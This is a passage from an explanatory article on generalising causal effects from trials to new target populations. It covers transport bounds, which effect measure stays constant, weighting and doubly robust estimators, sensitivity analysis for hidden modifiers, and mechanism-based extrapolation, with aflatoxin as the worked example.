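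Wide bounds can still settle a choice between treatments. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, consider an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and observes a reward. They use bounds from other settings to discard actions in advance. If between 63 and 73 per cent of patients would recover on one drug and between 20 and 55 per cent on another, a hospital need not try the second. The guarantee that Park and Lee prove for their learning procedure depends on the bounds being valid.

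### Limiting how far the target can differ

A selection node allows a mechanism to differ by any amount, even if the user is confident that the difference is small. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) lets the user state a limit on how far each mechanism might shift, and calculates an interval for the effect from those limits.

Suppose the outcome in the study averages 0 without treatment, and each unit of treatment adds 2. The user thinks a unit adds between 1.5 and 2.5 in the target, and that other causes shift the average there by at most 0.2. With one unit of treatment, the average outcome in the target must lie between 1.3 and 2.7. This calculation is easy to do by hand for a single equation. The method also does it for systems of linked equations, in which a small change in one mechanism can affect many variables.

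The work draws on the theory of causal abstraction, which relates a detailed causal model to a coarser one. As *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) explains, an exact abstraction gives the same result whether researchers intervene on the detailed model and then summarise, or summarise first and then make the corresponding intervention. Felekis and colleagues assume that the study and target share the same variables, causal diagram and possible interventions, and differ only in a known set of mechanisms. They do not attempt to use abstraction to export results between settings described with different variables, such as when one study recorded each food a child ate and another recorded only calories.

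Felekis and colleagues look for a single map that turns the results of every intervention in the study into the results of the same intervention in the target. If one exists, every effect transports, but several effects may each have a transport formula even when no single map covers them all. They prove when there is a map that adjusts only the parts of the model that differ between study and target. When there are hidden causes, their exact theorem does not cover interventions that set only some of the variables that share a hidden cause. It therefore does not apply to the smallest diagram for which transport fails, where treatment and outcome share a hidden cause and the user wants to set only the treatment. For that diagram, the user has to rely on the approximate method, whose intervals they derive only for linear models.

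They tested the intervals on simulated data with this same diagram. The treatment's coefficient was 0.5 higher in the target than in the study. When they allowed the coefficient to shift by up to 0.2 in either direction, the tighter of their two intervals for the treated outcome had an upper limit of 1.72, below the true value of 1.80. The intervals contained the true value when they also set the expected shift to 0.5, but that was exactly the size of the actual shift. In another simulation, where the targets had shifted further than the method allowed for, the tighter interval contained only 61 per cent of the true values for one intervention and 89 per cent for the other.

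The theorems guarantee an interval only for targets within the stated limits, so these failures do not contradict them. The failures show how much depends on choosing those limits well. The one test on real data used data on tree cover and dissolved oxygen in streams around Portland. The records from the target stream are purely observational, so they don't provide an experimental check on the method.

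### Which measure of the effect stays constant

Doctors often take a relative effect from a trial, such as a halving of risk, and apply it to patients at higher or lower risk than the participants. An ordinary selection diagram does not justify exporting the result this way.

Suppose that a treatment cuts the risk of a disease from 20 to 10 per cent in a trial. In the target, nobody takes the treatment yet and 60 per cent of people get the disease. Because the user doesn't know why the risk is higher there, a selection node has to point at the outcome, and the basic criterion fails. The user can still make a prediction by assuming that some measure of the effect is the same in both places:

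| Measure assumed constant | Value in the trial | Calculation for the target | Risk with treatment | Cases prevented per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 10 / 20 = 0.5 | 60 × 0.5 | 30% | 30 |
| Odds ratio | (10/90) / (20/80) = 0.444 | Odds of 60/40 × 0.444 = 0.667 | 40% | 20 |
| Risk difference | 10 − 20 = −10 points | 60 − 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Survival ratio | 90 / 80 = 1.125 | 40 × 1.125 = 45% escape the disease | 55% | 5 |

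The survival ratio compares the shares of people who do not get the disease. All four measures describe the trial equally well, but the benefits they predict in the target vary by a factor of six. The size of the trial does not affect this variation.

Huitfeldt and colleagues argue that knowledge of how a treatment works can justify choosing one effect measure over the others. The risk ratio is the same in the study population and the target setting if the treatment blocks the disease, whatever would have caused it, in people with a certain biological trait. The trait must be equally common in both, people who would fall ill without treatment must be as likely to have it as anyone else, and the treatment must not make anyone ill. If half the people have the trait, for example, the treatment prevents half of all cases, however many there would otherwise be.

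The survival ratio stays constant if the treatment removes one cause of the disease and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a water filter might remove a germ that would make one person in nine ill, independently of every other cause. In the trial, 90 per cent of people escape the other causes, so 90 per cent stay well with the filter and eight-ninths of those, or 80 per cent, stay well without it. In the target, the other causes are much more common, so only 45 per cent stay well with the filter and 40 per cent without it. The ratio is 9/8 in both settings, but the filter prevents only 5 cases per 100 people in the target, compared with 10 in the trial, because most people in the target who would have caught the germ would have fallen ill anyway.

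A constant risk difference of 10 points requires more contrived conditions. The treatment must save the same tenth of the population in both places, and whatever makes the disease more common in the target must never affect those people. The difference also can't be constant everywhere, because a risk of 5 per cent can't fall by 10 points.

The odds ratio has no comparably simple mechanism behind it. It stays constant if the treatment shifts everyone's log-odds of disease by the same amount and everyone has the same initial risk, but when people's risks differ, the overall odds ratio can differ from the one within each group. Suppose half the people have a risk of 20 per cent, which treatment cuts to 10, and half have a risk of 60 per cent, which it cuts to 40. The odds ratio is 0.444 in each half. The average risk falls from 40 to 25 per cent, which gives an odds ratio of 0.5. A population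 with a different mix can therefore have a different odds ratio even if the treatment works identically in each group.

An ordinary selection diagram cannot distinguish between these cases. As Huitfeldt and colleagues explain, when the conditions of a selection diagram hold, the whole distribution of outcomes under each treatment is the same in both populations once one adjusts for the right variables, so every standard effect measure is the same too. A constant risk ratio is a weaker assumption, because it allows the untreated risk to differ. Huitfeldt and colleagues concluded that relying on selection diagrams might lead researchers to reject useful ways of transporting an effect.

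In a post on the forum LessWrong, Carlos Cinelli and Judea Pearl replied that these results depend on constraints on the equation for the outcome, and that one can add such constraints to a selection diagram. The risk-ratio case shows how this can work. Let D be 1 for people who would get the disease without treatment, and B be 1 for people with the trait that lets the treatment block it. The outcome follows the rule

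Y = 1 if D = 1, unless both X = 1 and B = 1

The selection node points at D because the target has more causes of the disease, and it does not point at B. The risk without treatment is P(D = 1). If D and B are independent, the risk with treatment is P(D = 1) × P(B = 0), so the risk ratio is P(B = 0), which is 0.5 in both places. The target's risk without treatment is 0.60, so its predicted risk with treatment is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30.

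Drawing the diagram makes it easier to see what could go wrong. If the trait is rarer in the target, B should have a selection node. If something hidden affects both D and B, we can no longer multiply the two probabilities. For instance, if only a quarter of the people who would fall ill in the target have the trait, treatment cuts the risk to 45 per cent instead of 30.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Huitfeldt and colleagues are right that the arrows alone are not enough to export a risk ratio, but the extra knowledge can be added to the diagram, as Cinelli and Pearl argue. In both approaches, the 30 per cent prediction depends on biological evidence about the trait.

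The trial may also provide some evidence about which ratio is constant. If some of its participants had a 40 per cent risk without treatment, their risk with treatment should be 20 per cent under a constant risk ratio and 32.5 per cent under a constant survival ratio. An observed risk near 20 per cent would favour the risk ratio, although those participants may be at higher risk for different reasons than people in the target.

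Assuming a constant measure can also help compare treatments from separate trials. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (Ung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two trials of drugs for psoriasis, a skin disease. ACCEPT compared etanercept with ustekinumab, and PHOENIX 1 compared ustekinumab with a placebo. To compare etanercept with a placebo among ACCEPT's patients, we could assume that similar patients in the two trials would do equally well on the placebo. The weaker assumption is that the difference between ustekinumab and the placebo is the same for similar patients in both trials.

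Suppose, using invented numbers already adjusted for differences between the patients, that 60 per cent improve on etanercept and 70 per cent on ustekinumab in ACCEPT, while 65 per cent improve on ustekinumab and 5 per cent on the placebo in PHOENIX 1. Under the stronger assumption, etanercept beats the placebo by 60 − 5 = 55 points. Under the weaker one, with the difference held constant, ustekinumab's 60-point advantage over the placebo in PHOENIX 1 also applies in ACCEPT. Then 70 − 60 = 10 per cent of ACCEPT's patients would have improved on the placebo, and etanercept's advantage is 60 − 10 = 50 points. The weaker assumption requires a treatment that both trials tested, and the user must still choose whether to treat the difference or the ratio as constant.

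### A small new trial in the target

When the criterion is not met, the most direct response is to randomise the treatment in the target, so that the result reflects any difference in how people there respond. Doing this in the first few sub-districts of the Bangladesh nutrition project, before it expanded, might have shown that families were sharing the food.

A small trial in the target gives only an imprecise estimate. Suppose it has 100 people in each group, and 60 per cent of the untreated and 30 per cent of the treated get the disease. The margin of error on the 30-point difference is about 13 points either way. That is precise enough to reject a constant risk difference or a constant survival ratio, which predicted reductions of 10 and 5 points, but not a constant odds ratio, which predicted 20. Distinguishing a reduction of 10 points from one of 5 would take several thousand people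 in each group, and with a trial that large, the original trial would add little. Researchers would also have to export a small trial's result from the volunteers who joined it to everyone else in the target.

The new trial doesn't always have to measure the final outcome. In the earlier case, where an inherited tendency affects both New Yorkers' cholesterol and whether they take the drug, researchers could run a trial in New York for a few weeks and measure cholesterol instead of surveying enzyme activity. The long Los Angeles trial supplies the chance of avoiding heart disease at each cholesterol level. If 40 of 100 treated New Yorkers have low cholesterol, their predicted chance of avoiding heart disease is again 50 per cent. Leaving aside any error in the Los Angeles figures, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, half what it would be if researchers followed the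 same 100 people for years to see who developed the disease. The shorter trial still requires cholesterol to be S-admissible.

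## Estimating the effect in the target and testing how fragile the estimate is

The transport formulas so far treat every probability as known. In practice, the user has to estimate the effect from a limited number of trial participants and whatever data exist on the target. Statisticians usually name the target, list the effect modifiers, state their assumptions, estimate the effect, and then test how much the estimate would change if an assumption were wrong.

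### Naming the target and stating the assumptions

To estimate the effect in the target, researchers need data on the characteristics of the people in it. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) describes two ways of getting these data. In a nested design, researchers run the trial inside a sample of a broader population, so they also have data on people who refused to take part or were not invited. In a non-nested design, they combine the trial with a separate sample from the target, such as a survey. Either way, they need treatment and outcome data only from the trial.

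The study design affects what researchers can estimate. In a non-nested design, they often don't know what fraction of the non-participants they have sampled. According to *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019), they can then estimate average outcomes for people outside the trial, but not for participants and non-participants together. This limitation matters little if the trial enrolled only a tiny part of the population.

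The list of effect modifiers comes from the search for support factors and from the selection diagram. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, advise treating a variable as a modifier when in doubt, because most trials are too small to show whether it is one. The user should still check the diagram first, since adjusting for a variable like language skill in the New York example can make the prediction worse.

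The usual estimators then rely on four assumptions:

- **Soundness:** the trial gives a valid estimate of the effect in its own participants.
- **Equal effects:** people with the same values of the measured modifiers respond equally, on average, in the trial and the target.
- **Overlap:** every relevant kind of person in the target also had a chance of appearing in the trial.
- **Same treatment:** any difference in how the target delivers the treatment does not change its effect.

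Nguyen and colleagues add that both settings must measure the modifiers accurately and in the same way. They also note that only the effects have to be equal, not the outcomes, although this weaker assumption again limits the user to one measure of the effect.

### Three estimators

Suppose 1,000 people took part in the trial of the earlier treatment, which helps old people more than young people, and half of them received it. These numbers are again invented.

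| | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated | Effect | Share of trial | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 75% | 40% |
| Old | 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 25% | 60% |

The average effect is 0.15 in the trial and should be 0.22 in the target.

The weighting estimator makes the trial resemble the target by counting some participants more than others. Researchers put the trial data and the target sample into one file, and let R be 1 for trial participants and 0 for people in the target sample. Each participant with characteristics z gets a weight equal to the odds of being in the target sample:

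w(z) = P(R = 0 | z) / P(R = 1 | z)

If the target sample also has 1,000 people, it contains 600 old people, compared with 250 in the trial. Each old participant has a weight of 600/250 = 2.4, and each young one has a weight of 400/750 = 0.53. A target sample of 5,000 would make every weight five times larger without changing the estimate, which is

Σ wY / Σ w (over the treated) − Σ wY / Σ w (over the untreated)

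This gives 0.64 − 0.42 = 0.22. With many characteristics, there are too many combinations to count, so researchers usually predict R with a logistic regression and calculate the odds from that.

The outcome-modelling estimator applies the transport formula directly. Researchers use the trial to fit two models, m₁(z) for the average outcome of treated people with characteristics z and m₀(z) for untreated people. They then predict both outcomes for each of the n people in the target sample and average the differences:

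(1/n) Σ [m₁(z) − m₀(z)]

In the example, the models predict an effect of 0.10 for 400 people and 0.30 for 600, which again averages to 0.22.

Either method can fail if its model is wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines them by starting with the outcome model's predictions and using the weights to correct their errors. For each treatment x, the estimated average outcome in the target is

(1/n) Σ mₓ(z) (over the target sample) + Σ w(Y − mₓ(z)) / Σ w (over participants who received x)

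Suppose the researchers leave age out of the outcome model, so that it predicts the trial's average recovery rates for everybody, 67.5 per cent with treatment and 52.5 per cent without it. Those predictions alone give an estimated effect of 0.15. Among treated participants, the model's prediction is 2.5 points too low for the young and 7.5 points too high for the old. With the correct weights, the average error is 0.40 × 2.5 − 0.60 × 7.5 = −3.5 points, which corrects 67.5 to 64. The same calculation for untreated participants corrects 52.5 to 42, so the estimated effect becomes 0.22.

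If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each age group, so the wrong weights do not bias the estimate. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, describe the estimator as consistent if either model is correct, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow. If age is missing from both models, the estimate is 0.15. Double robustness therefore protects against a mistake in one of the two models, but not against an unmeasured effect modifier, a group that is absent from the trial, or a treatment that differs in the target setting.

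Nguyen and colleagues tested a related combination in simulations, weighting the trial before fitting the outcome model. Weighting removed the bias that arose when the outcome model was wrong about a modifier measured in both the trial and the target. When the model was right, weighting made the estimates less precise, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 93 to 94 per cent of the time. They recommend weighting unless the weighted and unweighted estimates are the same, in which case the unweighted one is good enough.

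### When few participants resemble the target

Weighting reduces precision because the result depends heavily on the participants with large weights. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the example, the weighted trial is about as precise as a trial of 605 people with the target's own mix of ages. The margin of error on the estimated effect of 0.22 is about 0.08, compared with 0.06 for a trial of 1,000 such people.

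The loss is much worse if the trial enrolled few old people:

| Old people in the trial | Weight of each young participant | Weight of each old participant | Effective sample size | Share old after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.53 | 2.4 | 605 | 60% |
| 5% | 0.42 | 12 | 136 | 60% |
| None | 0.40 | None exists | 1,000 | 0% |

When only 5 per cent of participants are old, those 50 people carry 60 per cent of the total weight, and the margin of error doubles to about 0.16. The large weights and small effective sample size are clear signs of this imprecision.

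When the trial has no old participants, these two diagnostics do not reveal the problem. Everyone in the trial is young and has the same weight, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000. The problem appears only when the weighted trial is compared with the target, because the trial has no old people and the target has 60 per cent. Researchers should therefore always report this comparison too. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention*, which exports the results of a trial from Zambia and South Africa, reports it before and after weighting as standardised mean differences (the difference between the two averages divided by the variable's standard deviation).

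An outcome model can hide the same gap. If it includes age in years, it will predict an effect for 80-year-olds from a trial in which nobody was over 60, by extending the trend among younger people. The prediction may be right, but the trial provides no evidence that the trend continues past age 60.

Yang and colleagues list several responses to poor overlap, including trimming and limiting the claim to the part of the target that the trial covers. A user whose trial had no old participants could report an effect of 0.10 for young people in the target and make no claim about the rest. A less drastic option is to limit the extreme weights. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* exports a trial of reducing older patients' blood pressure drugs to ordinary primary care, and truncates predicted probabilities of participation below 1 per cent to do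 this.

Limiting the weights makes the estimate more precise but introduces some bias. In the trial with 5 per cent old people, capping the weight of 12 at 6 raises the effective sample size from 136 to 249. But old people then make up only 43 per cent of the weighted trial, and the estimate falls from 0.22 to about 0.19.

Zou, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations*, accept that some extrapolation is unavoidable and try to make it explicit. Their model predicts outcomes partly from each person's estimated probability of joining the trial. Beyond the range seen in the trial, it extends that relationship as a straight line on a transformed scale. In their simulations, the model had smaller errors than competing methods, especially when the trial and the target were very different.

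They applied it to CODIACS, a trial of depression care for 150 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency. The targets were two groups of patients from All of Us, an American research programme with health records on more than a million people. The estimated benefit was larger in both groups than in the trial. The larger estimates could be correct, but they rest partly on assuming a straight-line relationship across a range where the trial had few or no patients, and nobody randomised care in the target groups to check them.

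### An HIV trial and the people infected ten years later

*Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (Cole and Stuart, 2010) is an early and influential demonstration of weighting. It uses ACTG 320, a trial that enrolled 1,156 American adults with HIV in 1996 and randomly assigned 577 to a new combination of three drugs, including the protease inhibitor indinavir, and 579 to an older combination without indinavir. Over about a year, the new combination roughly halved the rate of AIDS or death (hazard ratio 0.51, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.77).

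This result might not have applied to Americans living with HIV as a whole. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* notes that several trials by the same research network had smaller proportions of African-American and Hispanic women, and of patients over 40, than that population.

Cole and Stuart's target was everyone infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. They weighted the trial participants to match this population, using estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of the number of infected people in each combination of age, sex and race. The hazard ratio rose by about 12 per cent towards no effect, to 0.57, with an interval from 0.33 to 1.00. This rise is small compared with either interval. The loss of precision is clearer, since the upper limit now just reaches 1, the value that means no benefit.

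The weights could correct only for differences that the target data recorded. ACTG 320 admitted only people with 200 or fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per cubic millimetre of blood. This usually indicates advanced infection, and most newly infected people have higher counts. If the benefit depends on how advanced the infection is, much of the target had no counterpart in the trial, and diagnostics based on age, sex and race would not reveal this gap. Cole and Stuart's result depends on the assumption that they had measured everything that affects both participation and the size of the benefit.

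### Modifiers missing from the data

Sometimes the trial recorded a modifier but the target data did not. Nguyen and colleagues propose estimating from the trial how much the modifier changes the effect, then trying a range of plausible values for its average in the target. They illustrate the method on simulated participants who resemble the real ones, with ACTG 320's treatments and the same target.

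In the invented trial, suppose that 60 per cent of participants at every age had someone at home who reminded them to take the drug, and that these people gained 0.2 more than the others. The user doesn't know how common this help is in the target but thinks it is between 30 and 60 per cent at every age. The effect in the target is

0.22 + 0.2 × (share with help − 0.60)

which lies between 0.16 and 0.22. A survey that asks one question about help at home could settle the matter.

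If nobody recorded the modifier in either place, the user has to guess both numbers. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that the calculation has the same form:

effect in the target = adjusted estimate + β × Δ

β is how much the hidden modifier changes the effect, and Δ is how much more common it is in the target than in the trial among people with the same measured characteristics. A modifier that changes the effect by 0.2 and is 30 points more common in one setting shifts the result by 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. Both factors matter, so a powerful modifier that is equally common in both places does no harm.

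The proof assumes that the outcome changes linearly with the modifier. This is necessarily true for a binary modifier at each value of the measured characteristics, but it is an approximation for a modifier that comes in degrees.

This equation can also show how much less common a hidden factor would have to be in the target to overturn a conclusion. To cancel the whole effect of 0.22, a factor that raises the effect by 0.2 would have to be 110 points less common, which is impossible. One that raises it by 0.4 would have to be 55 points less common. The decision to buy the treatment can be more fragile than the conclusion that it helps. If the treatment is worth its cost only when the effect is at least 0.15, a factor that raises the effect by 0.2 needs to be only 35 points less common to reverse the decision.

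It is hard to know whether 35 points is a lot, so Asiaee and colleagues compare hidden modifiers with measured ones. For each modifier, they multiply the share it explains of the remaining variation in treatment effects by the share it explains of the remaining variation in who joined the trial. The robustness value is the smallest product that could overturn the conclusion. In their illustration, the robustness value is 0.04 and the product for age is 0.02, so a hidden modifier would have to be "twice as strong" as age. But bias grows with the square root of the product, so the hidden modifier would need to cause only about 1.4 times as much bias as leaving out age, which is less reassuring than "twice as strong" suggests.

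In the invented trial, leaving out age shifts the estimate by 0.07, from 0.22 to 0.15. A hidden modifier would have to shift it about three times as far to cancel the effect. This comparison is useful only if the measured variables include some important ones. A planner in Bangladesh who found that mothers' ages hardly mattered would still not know how much it matters who controls the household's food.

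Asiaee and colleagues tested the method on simulated and partly simulated data but did not export a real trial. Intervals that allowed only for this bias always missed the true effect when the researchers set the modifier's assumed strength below its true value, and always contained it when they set the strength high enough. In a simulation where the modifier's strength varied with a measured characteristic, the intervals contained the true effect less than 95 per cent of the time, even at the largest strength they tried. They nevertheless write that the bounds remain conservative when the model is wrong.

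### Bounds that do not require naming a modifier

Similar people in the study and the target might respond differently for reasons other than hidden modifiers. The target may deliver the treatment less carefully, or one person's outcome may depend on how many others are treated. A second paper by Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, sets a limit on the total difference rather than on one cause of it.

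Their limit is a number, Λ (lambda), of at least 1. Among people with the same measured characteristics and the same treatment, no outcome may be more than Λ times as likely in the target as in the trial, or less than 1/Λ times as likely. If Λ is 1, the trial's outcomes apply unchanged. For any larger Λ, the method finds the lowest and highest average effects that the limit allows.

Suppose Λ is 1.2. In the trial, 60 per cent of treated old people recover and 40 per cent do not. In the target, at most 1.2 × 40 = 48 per cent of treated old people fail to recover, so at least 52 per cent recover. By the same reasoning, at least 64 per cent of treated young people recover, and the lowest possible recovery rate for all treated people is 0.40 × 64 + 0.60 × 52 = 56.8 per cent. The highest possible rate without treatment is 48.3 per cent. The effect could therefore be as low as 0.085, and a similar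 calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.34.

The tipping point is the smallest Λ for which the interval includes zero. Here it is about 1.33, where recovery could be 52 per cent both with and without treatment. This worst case requires treated people to do worse in the target than in the trial while untreated people do better. The method allows this because it limits each group separately. If the differences between the trial and the target would push both groups in the same direction, the tipping point makes the estimate look more fragile than it is.

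The program Asiaee and colleagues provide for real data simplifies their theorem by requiring the probabilities to add up to one across each treatment group as a whole, rather than separately for the young and the old. In this example, it would err on the cautious side, giving a slightly wider interval, from about 0.06 to 0.35, and a tipping point of 1.28.

One of their simulations shows why a larger trial cannot replace this kind of analysis. They made the trial and the target differ in a hidden modifier and increased the trial from 200 to 5,000 participants. The ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, and the share that contained the true effect fell from about 50 per cent to under 10 per cent. The new bounds almost always contained the true effect when Λ was large enough. With Λ = 2, they were about a fifth as wide as bounds that assumed only that outcomes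 stay within a fixed range.

These results also come entirely from simulations, and Asiaee and colleagues call a study with real data an important next step. They have not yet worked out confidence intervals that combine the bounds with a trial's chance error. Choosing Λ is the harder problem for a user. Asiaee and colleagues suggest getting a rough sense of its scale by comparing outcomes between groups that differ in a known modifier, such as younger and older participants. In the invented trial, untreated young people are twice as likely to recover as untreated old people, which corresponds to a Λ of at least 2. If a hidden difference between the settings could matter as much as age does here, the user could not rule out that the treatment is harmful.

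### Working from published results

Most users never see a trial's individual records. If the published report gives the effect for each relevant subgroup, the user can still average these effects, weighted by each subgroup's share of the target, as in the calculation that gave 0.22. But reports often give effects by age and by sex separately, and not for combinations such as old women or young men. Separate effects are enough only if being old adds the same amount to the effect for women as for men.

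The target's records may be missing instead. Nguyen and colleagues' outcome model needs only the average of each modifier in the target. For weighting, a published table of the modifiers' joint distribution is enough if there are only a few categories, as in Cole and Stuart's case.

Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials*, need even less from the trial. They combine a published risk ratio with records of patients who received the treatment in ordinary care. If the risk ratio, RR, is the same for these patients as in the trial, dividing their risk by it gives the risk they would have had without treatment. The effect on them is therefore

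risk among treated patients × (1 − 1/RR)

Suppose that 12 per cent of treated patients die of a disease within 15 years, and that the published risk ratio is 0.75. Without treatment, 12/0.75 = 16 per cent would die, so the treatment prevents 4 deaths per 100 patients. Among low-risk patients, of whom 3 per cent die despite treatment, it prevents only 1 death per 100, and side effects might outweigh the benefit.

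Shook-Sa and colleagues developed the method for endocrine therapy, which blocks or reduces the hormones that help some breast cancers grow. They applied a published meta-analysis to English women diagnosed between the ages of 20 and 50 who received the therapy. Cancer trials usually report hazard ratios, which require a different formula. Hazard ratios are also harder to export because, like odds ratios, they can change with the mix of high-risk and low-risk patients.

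This method assumes that the risk ratio stays constant, and that assumption needs biological support. The estimate applies only to people who already receive the treatment. To estimate the effect on untreated patients, the user needs a sample of them and must assume that the ratio holds for them too. If 10 per cent of those patients die, a risk ratio of 0.75 implies that treating them would prevent 2.5 deaths per 100.

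## Using mechanisms when little is known about the target

Sometimes the target has no useful records and nobody can run a trial there. Toxicologists cannot randomly assign people to swallow a suspected poison, and a health ministry may have to decide on a programme that nobody in the country has tried. In such cases, one can ask whether the mechanism, the chain of causes through which the treatment acts, also exists in the target.

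### The extrapolator's circle

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks objected to this kind of reasoning in *Brute Science* (1996), a critique of animal experiments. They argued that testing a chemical in rats gives good evidence about people only if the chemical acts similarly in both. To establish that, researchers would have to find out how it acts in people, and then they would not need the rats.

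Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) and extended it to social science. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* quotes Steel asking how we could know that the two populations are similar in the relevant ways "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target". Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) gives a simple example in which a treatment X works in the study by changing Z, which changes the outcome Y. To check that the target has the same mechanism, the user could show that X affects Z there and that Z affects Y. But that would already show that X affects Y in the target, so the study would contribute nothing.

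A method for exporting a causal claim therefore has to work with information about the target that is not enough by itself to show whether the claim holds there. Steel adds that the method must work even when the study and target populations differ in ways that matter, because they almost always do.

One way to avoid the circle is what Steel calls simple induction, which is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This rule makes exporting easier when people know less about the target, because they have fewer reasons for doubt. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, accepts simple induction for parachutes, whose benefit is so large that differences in people's bones hardly matter. But species vary so much in what poisons them that a toxicity result in one is a poor default guide to another.

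### Comparative process tracing

Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing, which has four steps:

1. Learn the mechanism in the study population by looking for the distinctive traces that each stage would leave.
2. Use background knowledge to identify the stages at which the target is most likely to differ.
3. Compare the two populations at those stages and ignore the rest.
4. Where possible, compare a late stage instead of several early ones, because a difference earlier in the chain will show up there if it matters.

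Suppose that exposure to a chemical, C, causes a disease, Y, in animals through four intermediate stages:

C → A → B → D → E → Y

Researchers suspect that humans differ from the study population at steps B and E. If the chemical can cause the disease only by changing E, E is a bottleneck, and they need only check whether exposure changes E in humans. If exposure changes E, either B works similarly in humans or any difference at B does not matter. If exposure leaves E unchanged, some step in the chain fails in humans, but the check does not identify which one.

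The shortcut covers only what happens up to E, so the researchers still need grounds for thinking that E leads to the disease in humans. Comparing E will also miss any route that bypasses it. The researchers can't check whether exposure changes E unless some people, or at least some human cells, have been exposed.

*Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009) summarises a theorem that Steel uses to support the method. The theorem requires that, in the study population, the cause never promotes the outcome by one route while preventing it by another. The cause then promotes the outcome in the target if the mechanism is intact in at least some of the target's members. Like contextual unanimity, this requirement lets a user predict an effect's direction without knowing the mix of subgroups. Even if it holds in rats, humans may have an opposing route that rats lack.

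The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so the effect counts as positive even if only 1 per cent of people have the intact mechanism.

### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that grows on food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find that it causes cancer in mice. People who had eaten more of it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of that cancer. Researchers could not ethically run a trial, so they wanted to know whether humans were more like rats or mice.

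Aflatoxin is harmless until the liver converts it into a reactive form, in what toxicologists call phase I. Phase II then neutralises some of the reactive form. What remains can bind to DNA, and the resulting lumps, called adducts, can lead to mutations. The table combines Steel's account with later measurements of liver cells by Gerdemann and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*:

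| Stage | Mice | Rats | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I makes the reactive form | Yes, at a higher rate | Yes | Yes |
| Phase II neutralises it | Very effectively | Not enough to protect them | Poorly |
| The rest damages DNA | Relatively little | Yes, in living animals | Yes, in cells in a laboratory |
| Cancer follows | Not found | Yes | The question |

Steel concludes that the rat is the better model. The example also shows why it matters which stages researchers compare. Researchers who compared only phase I would have expected mice to be in more danger than rats. DNA damage is a better stage to compare because it comes after both phases and reflects their combined result.

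Researchers have also tested this explanation by changing phase II directly. Mice have high levels of an enzyme that neutralises the reactive form. The review *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation* (2020) reports that disabling the gene for this enzyme makes mice vulnerable to liver damage from aflatoxin. In rats, two compounds that raise detoxifying enzymes protect against the cancer. These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of species, which differ in many other ways, although the mouse experiment concerned liver damage, not cancer.

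The details have held up less well. Gerdemann and colleagues found that rat cells carried out the main phase II reaction about as well as mouse cells but still formed many adducts, so weak detoxification cannot fully explain why rats are vulnerable. They call the overall pattern of breakdown products in the three species "hardly comparable". But human cells carried out the main phase II reaction poorly or not at all, which supports the conclusion about humans.

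An inference about the size of the effect is less well supported. Trott reports that Steel noted more adducts in humans than in rats, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower limit for the effect in humans. Trott points out that this may compare human cells in a dish with cells in living rats. A more recent review, *Aflatoxin B1* (2026), reports the opposite order, with rat liver cells having the most adducts of the three species. Yet the review describes humans as highly susceptible and rats as intermediate, so the number of adducts is not a reliable guide to the species' relative susceptibility.

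It is debatable whether the researchers escaped the circle. They did in the sense that no single piece of human evidence was conclusive. But they knew a lot about the target from experiments on human cells and from surveys in which exposed people had more liver cancer even after adjustment for hepatitis B. Few users of a social programme would know nearly as much about their own target.

### Analogy

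The philosopher Francesco Guala treats such inferences as arguments by analogy. For example, if people and laboratory animals have the same symptoms, and a certain factor causes them in the animals, then it probably causes them in people too. In 2005 he required the two systems to be similar in all relevant respects. No animal meets that standard, so taken literally it leads to the same conclusion as LaFollette and Shanks. By 2010 he required similarity only in the respects that are relevant according to current background knowledge.

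Steel objected that Guala did not specify where to compare the study system and the target, so researchers would still have to test in the target whether a result carries over. He later conceded that his own method, comparative process tracing, is a kind of analogical reasoning, and Russo thinks the remaining disagreement is about details. Steel's version is more useful in practice because it gives researchers a way to choose what to compare.

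Guala's best example suggests a different way to avoid the circle. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission began selling broadcasting licences by auction and wanted rules that would prevent monopolies and help small businesses. Economists tried several sets of rules in laboratories, the commission adopted the ones that worked best, and the auctions went as expected. The commission could build the auction to match the laboratory, so it did not have to discover whether the two were alike. Reiss notes that this works only for new institutions that someone can design. A ministry that hands out bed nets, for example, can't design the households that receive them. Reiss also notes that some differences will remain even when the institution can be designed.

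### How far to trust a known mechanism

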